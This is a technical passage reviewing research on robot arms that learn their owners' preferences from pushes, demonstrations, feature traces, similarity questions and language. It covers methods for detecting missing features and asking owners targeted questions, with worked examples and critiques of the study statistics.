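In a simplified example, a person can push the arm only sideways or down, so k is 2. The woman pushes with a force of 3 sideways and 1 down, for an effort of 10. The robot's only feature is height, and a push of 1 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much with an effort of 1. The wasted effort is therefore 9, and β̂ is 0.11. If she had pushed 3 down and 0.5 sideways, the wasted effort would have been 0.25 and β̂ would have been 4.

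A robot can't estimate β separately from θ using ordinary orders, but it can with this method. Bobu and colleagues compare only pushes that lead to the same features, so the reward from those features cancels out. The pushes then differ only in effort, and the robot assumes that people prefer less of it.

A weakness of the formula is that pushing harder in the same direction can lower β̂. If the woman pushed four times as hard in the second direction, 12 down and 2 sideways, the wasted effort would be 4 and β̂ would fall from 4 to 0.25. A robot using the formula could therefore dismiss a forceful push about a feature already in its model, and people may well push harder when they are annoyed.

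The robot next needs the probability that the push concerned a feature it has. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and fitted one curve to the values of β̂ for known features and another to the values for missing ones. Suppose a particular β̂ is four times as common when the feature is missing. Starting from even odds, the robot then gives a probability of 20% that the push concerned a known feature. It updates its weights by

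new θ = old θ + α × w × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the speed of learning. (They write the rule for costs rather than rewards, so theirs has a minus sign.) The factor w is 1 if the robot is certain that the push concerned a known feature, which gives the ordinary learning rule, and 0 if it is certain that it did not. In between, w also depends on how well the change in features fits the robot's weights compared with random noise.

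### The two studies of corrections

In the first study, 12 people pushed a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup. Bobu and colleagues asked them to correct the cup's angle, its height above the table or its distance from the person, with a single push each time the arm moved. The robot did not learn during the sessions. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of the features. The same push could therefore count as a correction to a known feature in one calculation and to a missing feature in another.

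The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), though they varied widely because some people pushed more accurately than others. When the robot lacked the feature, the estimates were close to zero. Pushes about missing features still changed the known features by a fair amount, so an ordinary learning robot would have learned the wrong things from them. The 521 degrees of freedom come from many pushes by only 12 people, with pushes often scored more than once. The difference in averages also does not show how often the robot would misjudge a single push.

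The second study tested the full method while the arm was learning. Twelve participants, six women and six men, corrected the arm in four tasks. In two tasks it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both an ordinary learning robot and one that estimated β. The order was random, and participants didn't know how either robot worked. Before each task, the researchers showed them the faulty path and the path to teach instead.

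The main measure was regret, defined here as the difference between the features of the path the arm took and those of the path it should have taken. Estimating β significantly lowered regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β also changed its weights less during a task (p = 0.0025), which suggests that it made fewer mistaken inferences from the corrections.

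The result for known features is encouraging, because a robot that doubts its owner's corrections could easily become slow to learn from good ones. But it does not prove that the two methods are equally good. A study of twelve people could be too small to detect a modest difference, and the researchers did not test whether any loss stayed below a stated limit.

Participants rated the robots on seven-point scales. They reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046); for example, they less often had to undo their own corrections. The published F(1,7) = 9.15 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the degrees of freedom are probably wrong, but the difference is significant either way. Ratings of whether the robot completed the task correctly (p = 0.348) and understood how the person wanted it done (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly. That makes sense because neither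 robot could learn a preference about a feature it lacked, and estimating β only stopped the robot from learning something else instead.

The twelve participants in the second study were all aged 18 to 30 and came from the campus community, and ten had technical backgrounds. They were teaching the robot preferences that the researchers had given them. People at home would first have to notice what bothered them, and they might change their minds halfway through. The second study also did not include the push away from the body, which appeared only in the first study, as one of the single pushes.

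### Demonstrations

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole job. The paper also reports the two studies of corrections again, with the same participants and figures, so it is not an independent replication. The new evidence comes from 12 people who moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table with a laptop on it.

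The robot could do this calculation after the demonstration, so it had time to estimate β and the weights together. It had features for the efficiency of the movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop, and it considered 19 sets of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The researchers fixed the length of the weight vector θ so that the robot would not confuse it with β.

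The method gave the results it should in two tasks. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

The other two cases were harder. The researchers again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but with a different starting position. Some people's paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with a high β that the person was protecting the laptop. Other people took a short path past the laptop, and from one of those the robot correctly inferred that it did not understand. With all 12 demonstrations, β stayed low, although the laptop explanation was slightly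 more probable than the others.

In the last case, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for distance from the table. It added up this distance over the whole path, so the best demonstration by its formula would move the cup straight down to the table and then slide it along. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as one would with coffee. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the robot could not settle on one set of weights. It inferred the right weights when it had all twelve demonstrations.

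### Why more features can hide a missing one

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps their biggest limitation is that a robot can explain a person's behavior fairly well even when it lacks the right feature. They warn that this is more likely with a more expressive feature set, where "there might always be some hypothesis that explains the input".

The woman's push shows why. Suppose the robot also has a feature for distance from the edge of the table, which here changes only when the arm moves sideways. Her push of 3 sideways and 1 down then gives these estimates:

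| Features the robot must account for | Least push with the same effect | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 down | 9 | 0.11 |
| Distance from the table edge | 3 sideways | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 3 sideways and 1 down | 0 | No upper limit |

With both features, only her actual push produces the same effect, so the robot finds no wasted effort. It is therefore completely confident that it understands her, even though it still has no feature for her body. In general, each additional feature rules out some of the easier pushes, which can only reduce the wasted effort and raise β̂.

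In their work on corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature, which avoids the result in the last row of the table. But each added feature still increases the chance that one will happen to line up with the push, as the table edge does here.

This is in tension with the advice from Milli and colleagues to err on the side of too many features. A robot with few features will often notice that it doesn't understand, and one with every feature the person cares about isn't missing anything. The risk is greatest for a robot in between, which has enough features to explain almost any push but lacks the one that matters. The burn-in test can miss the same problem, since a robot with half the features usually passes it.

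Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting more evidence from more varied situations. A wrong hypothesis can explain one push, but it is less likely to explain twenty pushes in different places. The 12 demonstrations from the different starting position support this, because some of them misled the robot but the whole set did not. The situations must vary in ways that separate the candidate explanations, however. If a person always sits behind the laptop, even a hundred pushes away from them would not help the robot tell whether it should avoid the person or the laptop.

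People can also make the reason for a correction clearer by moving objects instead of the arm. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. If the person moves the laptop while the robot's path stays fixed, only the laptop can explain the correction. They tested this with a harmless cup beside the laptop. None of their models learned from movements of the arm that only the laptop mattered. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned something close to the right feature. The researchers made all the movements themselves, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary users would think to correct a robot by moving objects.

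### Later tests, and other reasons for a low β

Zurek and colleagues tested the idea with 11 people who steered a simulated arm from a keyboard. The robot computed an estimate of β, written β̂, for each goal it knew and blended its own movements with the person's. The person's share of control was 1/β̂ for the most likely goal, and the person had full control when β̂ was 1 or less. For known goals, this robot was about as helpful as an older one that took over more as the arm approached a goal. When the person wanted an unknown goal, or wanted to pour from the cup, which the robot did not know how to do, people made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) with the new robot than with the older one, which pulled them towards a known goal so that they had to steer against it. With the new robot, they did about as well on these tasks as with no help.

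In effect, this robot infers what the person wants when it can make sense of their input and otherwise obeys, which is the behavior Milli and colleagues wanted their test to produce. It can do this because the person steers continuously. But a push on an arm lasts only a moment, and if the arm ignores what the push meant, it returns to the path the person objected to.

A low β alone doesn't show whether the robot is missing a feature or the person is clumsy. Zurek and colleagues caution that a very clumsy operator heading for a known goal may look like someone with a new goal. Ghosal and colleagues treat β as a measure of this kind of noise and fit it to each type of feedback. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, and the gradually lowered coffee cup looks like a case of a wrong model.

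*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds the case of a feature that the robot learned in one setting and can't apply in another. The robot learned to avoid a laptop in one place, and then somebody moved the laptop. When a person pushes the arm away from the new position, none of the robot's features explains the push. The robot therefore shifts both paths back to where the laptop used to be and estimates β again. If a feature now explains the push, the robot moves that feature along with the laptop. If none does, it concludes that a feature is missing. The researchers demonstrated this only in simulation, with one laptop and one vase. The designer also has to choose in advance the threshold below which β counts as low.

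That choice is a practical problem for all these detectors. If the expected noise is set badly, the robot goes back to learning from every push. Bobu and colleagues had to calibrate their method with pushes whose purpose they already knew, and could not yet automate the calibration. People who buy a robot arm for their home are unlikely to provide such pushes before using it.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used a larger collection of corrections, 876 from 120 people, and learned from when people stepped in as well as from what they did next. The corrected movement was especially useful for inferring the person's goal, and the robot's behaviour before the correction helped predict when people would intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald did not test for missing features, but the timing of corrections could help detect them too. If people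 keep stopping the arm at the same point after it has supposedly learned what they want, its features probably leave something out.

Detecting that a feature is missing does not tell the robot what the feature is. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low, the robot might stop and ask for clarification, or disregard the correction and carry on. Disregarding it keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but leaves the arm too close to the woman. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a low β prompts the robot to ask the person to teach it the missing feature.

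## Experiments in which people teach a robot new features

A designer worried about omitting a feature could avoid listing features at all. In deep inverse reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the reward directly from the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of every object on the desk. The raw state contains most of what people care about, so little is left out. But a flexible network can fit the same demonstrations with many different reward functions, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to tell them apart.

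Suppose the owner guides the arm around the laptop once, holding the cup upright. The owner may want to protect the laptop, but, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* points out, the robot could also conclude that the owner wants the cup kept upright or likes curved paths. All three explanations fit the demonstration, but they lead to different behaviour once somebody moves the laptop. A robot that protects the laptop avoids its new position, while one that only keeps the cup upright may carry the cup over the keyboard.

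A robot with two or three hand-written features has far fewer explanations to rule out, so it can learn from one demonstration or even one push. But because it considers only those explanations, it misreads a person whose reason is not among them.

In 2021, Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan proposed a compromise called Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which they extended in 2022. A person teaches the robot one feature at a time, and the robot then uses pushes or demonstrations only to learn the features' weights.

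### Feature traces

Suppose the arm has features for the cup's height and angle but none for the laptop, and the owner pushes it away from the keyboard. FERL then works as follows:

1. The robot estimates β from the effort wasted in the push. If β is below a threshold, which was 0.1 in the experiments, the robot stops and asks the owner to teach it a feature.
2. The owner gives several feature traces, which are movements along which the new feature steadily falls. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner holds the arm directly above it and leads the arm away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.
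3. The robot turns each trace into ordered pairs of states. The feature should be higher in any earlier state than in any later one, so a trace with 31 states, about the average in the experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs.
4. The robot trains a small neural network, φ, to reproduce these orderings.
5. The robot adds φ to its feature set with a weight of zero and goes back to the original push. The push made the cup less close to the laptop, so the weight becomes negative and the robot plans a path that stays farther away.

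Training uses the formula for noisily rational choice, with the feature's value in place of the reward. The probability that the feature is higher in state s than in state s′ is

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

If φ is 2 directly above the laptop, 1 at 15 centimetres and 0 at 30, the formula gives 73% for each neighbouring pair and 88% for the farthest pair. Training adjusts the network to make the orderings in the traces as probable as possible. The robot also assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest, so training pushes the probability towards 50% for any two starting states or any two final ones. The owner can override this assumption by giving a percentage, for instance when a trace starts where the feature is only half as strong.

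People are bad at putting exact numbers on their preferences, and a trace requires them only to put states in order. Traces also pass through places that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space right above the keyboard, so the robot gets information about bad states as well as good ones. However, the order alone does not determine how quickly the owner's concern fades along a trace, so the robot's estimate of this depends on how the network happens to fit the pairs.

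### Tests with experts and novices

The researchers first taught six features to a seven-joint arm themselves. They compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Overall, the learned features were much more accurate than an untrained network (p < 0.0001). Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and distance from the laptop. The hardest feature had high values above either of two objects and somewhat high values between them, and the robot learned only its rough shape.

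The network learned the finer detail when the researchers cut its input from 27 numbers to the nine that mattered, the positions of the gripper and the two objects. With so few traces, a network that received all 97 numbers in the full description of the scene often picked up accidental correlations, much as the learned rewards of Tien and colleagues did. A designer who uses FERL therefore still has to choose which measurements the robot can learn from, and traces can't teach a feature that depends on anything else.

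The researchers then compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning. In some tests, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. In the rest, it started with no features and had to learn a reward that depended on one, two or three. FERL received up to ten traces per missing feature, plus a few pushes or demonstrations to set the weights. Deep inverse reinforcement learning received up to ten demonstrations per missing feature, which gave it more data because a demonstration was about twice as long as a trace.

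| Who taught the features | What the robot lacked | How FERL compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on the real arm | One feature | More accurate reward with any amount of data (p < 0.0001) and better paths (p = 0.0001) |
| Experts, on the real arm | All features | More accurate reward overall (p < 0.0001), but better paths only if two or three features mattered |
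| Novices, on a simulated arm | One feature | More accurate reward (p < 0.0001) |
| Novices, on a simulated arm | All features | No significant difference |

When one feature was missing, extra demonstrations did not steadily improve deep inverse reinforcement learning, and its accuracy depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. Ten demonstrations are very few for a neural network, though, and the researchers accept that more might remove this weakness. The comparison tests how much a robot can learn from a patient owner, which is what matters for a household arm.

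The novices were 12 people aged 18 to 30 from the campus community, 11 of them men and all with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they took part online and dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After a ten-minute practice session, each gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from the laptop and distance from a person. Their features were much more accurate than an untrained network and did not differ significantly from an expert's (p = 0.096). Several participants said they knew what they wanted to show but the mouse made it difficult.

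The novices' features were good enough when the robot was missing only one feature and the rest of its set was sound. When the robot had to build the whole reward from novices' features, the errors added up and FERL lost its advantage. The comparison favored the other method, because it learned from experts who had used the real arm. But experts also supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set FERL's weights, so no novice taught a complete reward.

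The researchers also told participants which features to teach. At home, an owner would first have to work out what was bothering them, and a feature such as comfort may be too vague to show as a movement.

A badly taught feature could mislead the robot as much as a missing one. One proposed safeguard is to estimate β again after the lesson and reject the new feature if the robot still cannot explain what the person did, but the researchers did not test this. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) adds that the robot needs to tell a missing feature from a poorly learned one, which calls for more examples rather than a new lesson. *Robots That Know What to Ask* studies a related request, in which a robot arm names the feature that its owner's teaching has left underspecified.

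### Matching the robot's representation to the person's

A representation is the set of quantities that a robot or a person extracts from raw observations and uses to judge what is going on. A feature set is one kind of representation. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 100 papers and argues that robots should learn people's representations directly, before learning any task. People base their demonstrations and corrections on their own representation, but the robot interprets them using its own. If the two don't match, the robot can learn the wrong lesson from good teaching.

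They define the alignment between the robot's representation, φ_R, and the person's, φ_H, as

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of dimensions in φ_R)

The sum runs over all situations the robot and the person might observe. F is a matrix that turns the robot's features into weighted sums, and the first term measures how closely the best such sums reproduce the person's features. The second term is a penalty of size λ for each dimension the robot uses, and the designer chooses λ.

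Because only weighted sums are allowed, a robot scores well only if it can recover the person's features easily. For example, a robot can compute the distance between the gripper and the laptop from their raw coordinates, but not with a weighted sum. A robot that has only raw coordinates therefore gets a low score, even though it has all the information.

The size of λ decides the trade-off between covering what matters and leaving out what doesn't. Suppose a person cares about distance from the laptop and distance from people. Across 100 situations, these two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A robot that lacks one of them makes a squared error of about 100 in total. Three possible robots then score as follows:

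| The robot's features | Squared error | Alignment if λ = 5 | Alignment if λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop only | 100 | −105 | −120 |
| Both distances | 0 | −10 | −40 |
| Both distances and eight irrelevant features | 0 | −50 | −200 |

The robot with exactly the right features does best in both columns. With λ = 5, the robot with eight extra features does better than the robot missing one, which agrees with the advice from Milli and colleagues. With λ = 20, the robot missing one does better. A sensible value of λ depends on how much teaching the robot will get, since irrelevant features do little harm after hundreds of varied orders but can easily mislead a robot that has received one push.

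The penalty also treats all irrelevant features alike. A random number and a joint angle that happens to vary with the laptop distance each add λ to the penalty, although the joint angle is far more likely to mislead the robot. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve the optimisation problem. They also describe cases where copying the person would be a mistake, such as when the robot can see a useful tool that the person can't. The robot should then teach the person about the tool.

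Their survey found no kind of representation that avoids the trade-off. Learning from raw observations requires a lot of varied data, and writing a feature list requires an expert who can foresee what people will care about. Networks that learn features from unlabelled data require little from the user, but the features they find may be unrelated to what people care about. The few studies that measured alignment suggest that direct teaching helps. In the FERL experiments, rewards built on taught features had about a third of the error of rewards learned from raw states, but the errors were comparable when the features were noisy.

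### Asking which movements are alike

FERL requires the owner to know which feature is missing and to teach it separately. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most alike. Suppose one path passes to the left of the laptop, another passes to the right, and a third crosses the left edge of the keyboard. The left-hand path looks most like the one over the keyboard, but an owner worried about the laptop will pair the left-hand and right-hand paths because both avoid it. This answer is evidence that closeness to the laptop matters and that which side the robot passes on doesn't.

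A neural network converts each path into a short list of numbers. If the person says that paths A and B are alike and C is the odd one out, training reduces the loss

max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + α, 0) + max(d(A,B) − d(B,C) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two paths' lists and α is a margin. The loss reaches zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least the margin. The robot can then learn an individual's reward from these short lists instead of from raw paths.

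Learning a whole representation at once takes many answers. In a simulated arm task, each path consisted of 2,037 numbers and the simulated person cared about four features. With 100 answers, the learned representation did not help predict preferences, but with 1,000 it beat every alternative. One alternative, learning the representation from people's preferences between paths, often did worse than a random, untrained network, probably because it taught the robot features that were only correlated with what people wanted.

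Ten people then answered 100 questions each about a simulated arm, in a version of the task with only two features. A representation trained on their pooled answers predicted the two features about twice as well as an untrained network did (p < 0.0001). It also predicted participants' preferences better (p = 0.025), even for a person whose answers were left out of the training (p = 0.043). A manufacturer could therefore collect such answers once, and each buyer would need to teach only the weights. The robot might still lack a feature for a buyer's unusual concern.

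The benefit was much smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Some participants judged the same movements differently depending on the camera angle, and others struggled when the paths differed in both features. If one path matches a second in its distance from the laptop and a third in its height, which of them seems more similar to it depends on which feature the person cares about more. What people notice is evidently hard to separate from what they prefer, although Bobu and colleagues had hoped that similarity questions would do this.

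### Robots that learn from camera images

In the FERL and SIRL experiments, the robot received the exact positions of the objects. A robot that has only camera images must also learn which parts of the picture matter, and that can take far more teaching. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that collecting 200 rankings of robot videos for one task took about a day.

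They reduced the human input needed by using the rankings only to adjust the network that processes the images. A person ranks three videos by preference, and training makes the network represent the best video as closer to the middle one than to the worst. The robot can then compute a reward without further human input by measuring how closely a new video can be matched, frame by frame, to one the person liked. *What Matters to You?* (2023), an earlier version of this work, also uses comparisons among three videos to define alignment. The robot's representation matches the person's if, for any three videos, whichever of the first two is more similar to the third in one representation is also more similar in the other. Unlike the formula with F and λ, this definition doesn't require measuring the person's internal representation directly.

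Tian and colleagues tested the method, RAPL, on a real arm that had already learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each. The person wanted it to pick up a cup by the handle, a fork by the handle and a bag of chips by the edge. RAPL learned from 20 rankings per task and used its reward to generate 200 more, which then retrained the arm. Ordinary preference learning, which trains a network to predict the reward straight from the images, received either 20 or 60. The scores below are the share of 15 trials in which the arm did the task as the person wanted:

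| Task | Before retraining | Ordinary, 20 rankings | Ordinary, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings, all by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is one or two attempts, so the table doesn't show whether RAPL did better or worse than learning from 100 hand-made rankings. Its lead over ordinary preference learning with the same 20 rankings is much clearer. In a simulated version of such a task, Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image influenced each network. The ordinary network relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL's network relied mostly on the objects and the place where they had to go.

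RAPL learns what matters for one preference, so it has to start again with new rankings when the person's wishes concern something else. Its features are also numbers inside a network, so an owner can't read them to check whether they include the laptop.

### Saying what matters, and removing features

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 let people state what matters in words and use demonstrations for the rest. In *CIVIL* (2025), people use markers and spoken or written explanations while they demonstrate a task. The robot uses these to keep the relevant objects in its camera images and remove details that might confuse it. Once it has learned, it no longer needs the markers or the explanations. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses instructions to work out which parts of the raw state are irrelevant, then trains the reward not to change when those parts do. It performed up to 15% better than earlier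 methods that combined language with demonstrations, while using up to 4.7 times less data.

FERL only adds features, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) shows why that can become a problem. Its method, FLEX, uses a language model to edit the feature set in response to a typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It can add a feature for the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature for a bowl that doesn't matter.

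In simple grid worlds, where 1 is the best possible reward and 0 the worst, a method that could only add features scored 1.00 when one was missing. When an existing feature was too narrow, it scored 0.59 and FLEX scored 0.91. When the feature set needed all three kinds of edit, it scored 0.69 and FLEX scored 0.99. The researchers then gave a simulated arm five corrections in a row, changing the objects on the table each time. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the method that only added features got worse as it accumulated irrelevant ones.

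Extra features did no lasting harm in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, but those features were independent and the robot received up to 100 orders. A household robot gets only a few corrections, about objects that tend to stay in the same places. It therefore makes more sense to include too many features in the list a robot starts with than in one that grows with every complaint, unless the robot can also drop features.

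Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, gave typed corrections to FLEX and two other methods. They rated FLEX higher than the method that only added features, both at understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and at avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). They watched a simulated arm because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that might have been unsafe on a real one. As in the earlier studies, the researchers told participants which preference to teach.

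FLEX uses a correction to decide which features matter, but not how much they matter. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX does not use the words "even further" to adjust how heavily it weights distance from the laptop. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. An owner who would rather risk an old laptop than have hot coffee pass close to a guest might have to explain that more than once.

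## Experiments in which language models pick the features and the robot asks questions

A robot that learns features from its owner depends on the owner to notice which features are missing and teach them. By 2025, language models could do much of this work. Given a description of the task and the objects on the desk, a model can list features the owner might care about and write code to compute them.

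*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, called ALGAE. The robot plans the best path it can with its current features, then gives the language model GPT-4o that path and the owner's demonstration. GPT-4o names one feature that would explain the difference and writes a function to measure it. The robot adds the feature, estimates the weights again, and repeats the process until its path is close enough to the demonstration. In the simulated experiments, the robot measured closeness using the true features, which it would not have in a home.

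Peng and colleagues also tested a robot that took on, all at once, every feature GPT-4o suggested from the task description alone. They scored both robots from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In a simulated coffee task where the laptop moved after the lesson, ALGAE scored 0.93 and the robot with the full list scored 0.54. The full lists tended to include many irrelevant features, and the robot gave weights to those too. ALGAE did only slightly better, 0.53 to 0.50, when the feature that mattered was distance from a person.

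A language model thus makes it easy to add the laptop to the feature list, but learning from a few demonstrations how much the owner cares about the laptop is harder.

### Indifference and inattention

Suppose the owner guides the robot's arm across the desk several times while concentrating on keeping the coffee away from a guest. The cup passes 10 centimetres from the laptop in one demonstration and 45 in another. The owner may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or may have been too focused on the guest to think about it.

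*Robots That Know What to Ask* explains why the robot cannot tell which. Its model of the owner has a separate β for each feature, which measures how reliably the owner acts on that feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each β appears only multiplied by its weight. The product is 0 for an owner who cares about the laptop but pays it no attention (θ₁ = 2, β₁ = 0), and also for an owner who doesn't care about it (θ₁ = 0). The two would therefore produce any set of demonstrations with the same probability.

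Assuming the wrong β only rescales the weights that a maximum likelihood robot infers, unless the person's β differs between features, in which case the ratios between the weights are wrong too. Suppose the owner's weights are 2 for distance from the laptop and 1 for distance from people, with a β of 0.1 for the laptop and 1 for people. A robot that assumes one β infers weights in proportion to the products, 0.2 and 1. It concludes that people matter five times as much as the laptop, although the owner cares twice as much about the laptop. It therefore takes the straight path over the keyboard, a loss of 4 for this owner. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the robot more confident in the wrong ratio.

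### Finding the feature that the owner neglected

The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* relies on people's tendency to hold steady whatever they are paying attention to. Suppose in five demonstrations the cup passes 38, 40, 41, 39 and 42 centimetres from the guest, and 10, 35, 20, 45 and 15 centimetres from the laptop. The sample variances are 2.5 and about 212, which suggests that the owner was paying attention to the guest and not to the laptop.

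A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so the researchers simulated people who attended to each possible combination of features and recorded how much each feature varied. If a variance of 212 is nine times as common among simulated people who ignored the laptop as among those who attended to it, a robot that starts from even odds and observes that variance becomes 90% sure that its owner ignored the laptop. The robot compares every possible set of ignored features in this way and picks the most probable one. Four features give 16 possible sets, and eight give 256.

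According to the paper, lessons can also fail to teach a feature because it hardly changes, for example when an obstacle always sits at the edge of the workspace. The test would count such a feature as well taught because its variance is low.

Features that the owner doesn't care about also vary a lot, and a robot that asked about all of them would soon annoy the owner. So before running the test, the researchers have GPT-5.2 judge whether each feature matters for the task and drop those it considers irrelevant. The robot then tells the owner which remaining feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature.

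Finally, the robot fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations. The laptop gets a low β in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and the other features get the reverse. The weights are therefore little affected by the careless laptop distances in the original demonstrations, or by anything the owner did to the other features while concentrating on the laptop in the new ones.

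### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

The researchers first simulated an arm carrying coffee. Its owner gave ten demonstrations that completely ignored one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five more about whichever features the robot named. When the owner had neglected one feature, the robot learned the owner's reward faster than robots that named features at random, and it came close to a robot that knew which feature to name. When that feature was height above the table, there was little left to learn, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway. When the owner had neglected two features, the size of the robot's advantage depended on which two they were. The method still matched or beat naming features at random after the researchers added four irrelevant objects, which GPT-5.2 had to filter out.

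These simulated owners neglected features exactly as the variance test assumes. They also cared about all four relevant features, so the simulation left out half of the original problem, the case where the owner truly doesn't mind about the laptop.

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. The robot either asked for demonstrations without saying why, showed its current path first, or named the feature it was unsure of. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop, under all three conditions. When the robot named a feature, it was always the right one, so the study tested how the robot asks separately from whether it can identify the feature it is unsure of.

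When the robot named the feature in its request, its reward rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no context and by 0.016 when it showed its path. Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both), but all three changes were small.

The gain came largely from the change in β. Without it, the demonstrations in which the robot had named the feature lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others. When the researchers applied the same change to the demonstrations from all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Asking the question helped mainly because the robot then knew what the person was attending to. A robot that only shows its path can't assume it knows this, and people who watched the path often misidentified the feature the robot was getting wrong.

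The question was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer to the laptop than in the other conditions. Others kept the arm as far away as they could. In the task about distance from a person, the standard deviation of that feature across participants was 0.099 when the robot named it and 0.022 when it gave no context. Demonstrating a comfortable distance teaches the robot a different preference from demonstrating the greatest possible distance, so the robot may need to ask a more precise question.

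Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload (p = 0.48). Five participants preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance.

### Choosing between two movements

Asking for more demonstrations requires more work from someone who has already had trouble demonstrating the feature. In a follow-up study, Merker and colleagues instead had the robot show people two movements and ask which they preferred.

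Standard methods start from whatever the robot believes after the demonstrations, so the robot uses its first questions to correct mistakes in that belief. Merker and colleagues edit the belief before the robot asks anything. They approximate it with a normal distribution over the weights, then treat three kinds of features differently. In the table, precision is one divided by the variance, so a weight with higher precision is harder to change.

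| Kind of feature | Starting estimate of the weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | As the demonstrations justify |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so the answers alone set the weight |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Up to the median precision of the well-taught features |

GPT-5.2 judges each feature ten times, and a feature counts as irrelevant if most of those judgments are "irrelevant". The robot then holds the feature's weight near zero, with a precision proportional to the share of "irrelevant" judgments. If GPT-5.2 judges the bowl irrelevant six times out of ten, the robot uses 60% of the median precision.

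The robot then picks the question whose answer should tell it most about the weights. Suppose it is sure how much the owner cares about distance from people, but thinks the weight on distance from the laptop is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and β is 0.5. It could show two paths that are identical except that one passes 30 centimetres farther from the laptop. An owner with a weight of 2 would choose the farther path 95% of the time, and one with a weight of 0 would choose it half the time. The answer would give the robot about 0.21 bits of information on average. Two paths that differ only in their distance from people would give it no information, since both owners would answer alike. With the edited belief, the robot therefore asks mostly about underspecified features without a separate rule.

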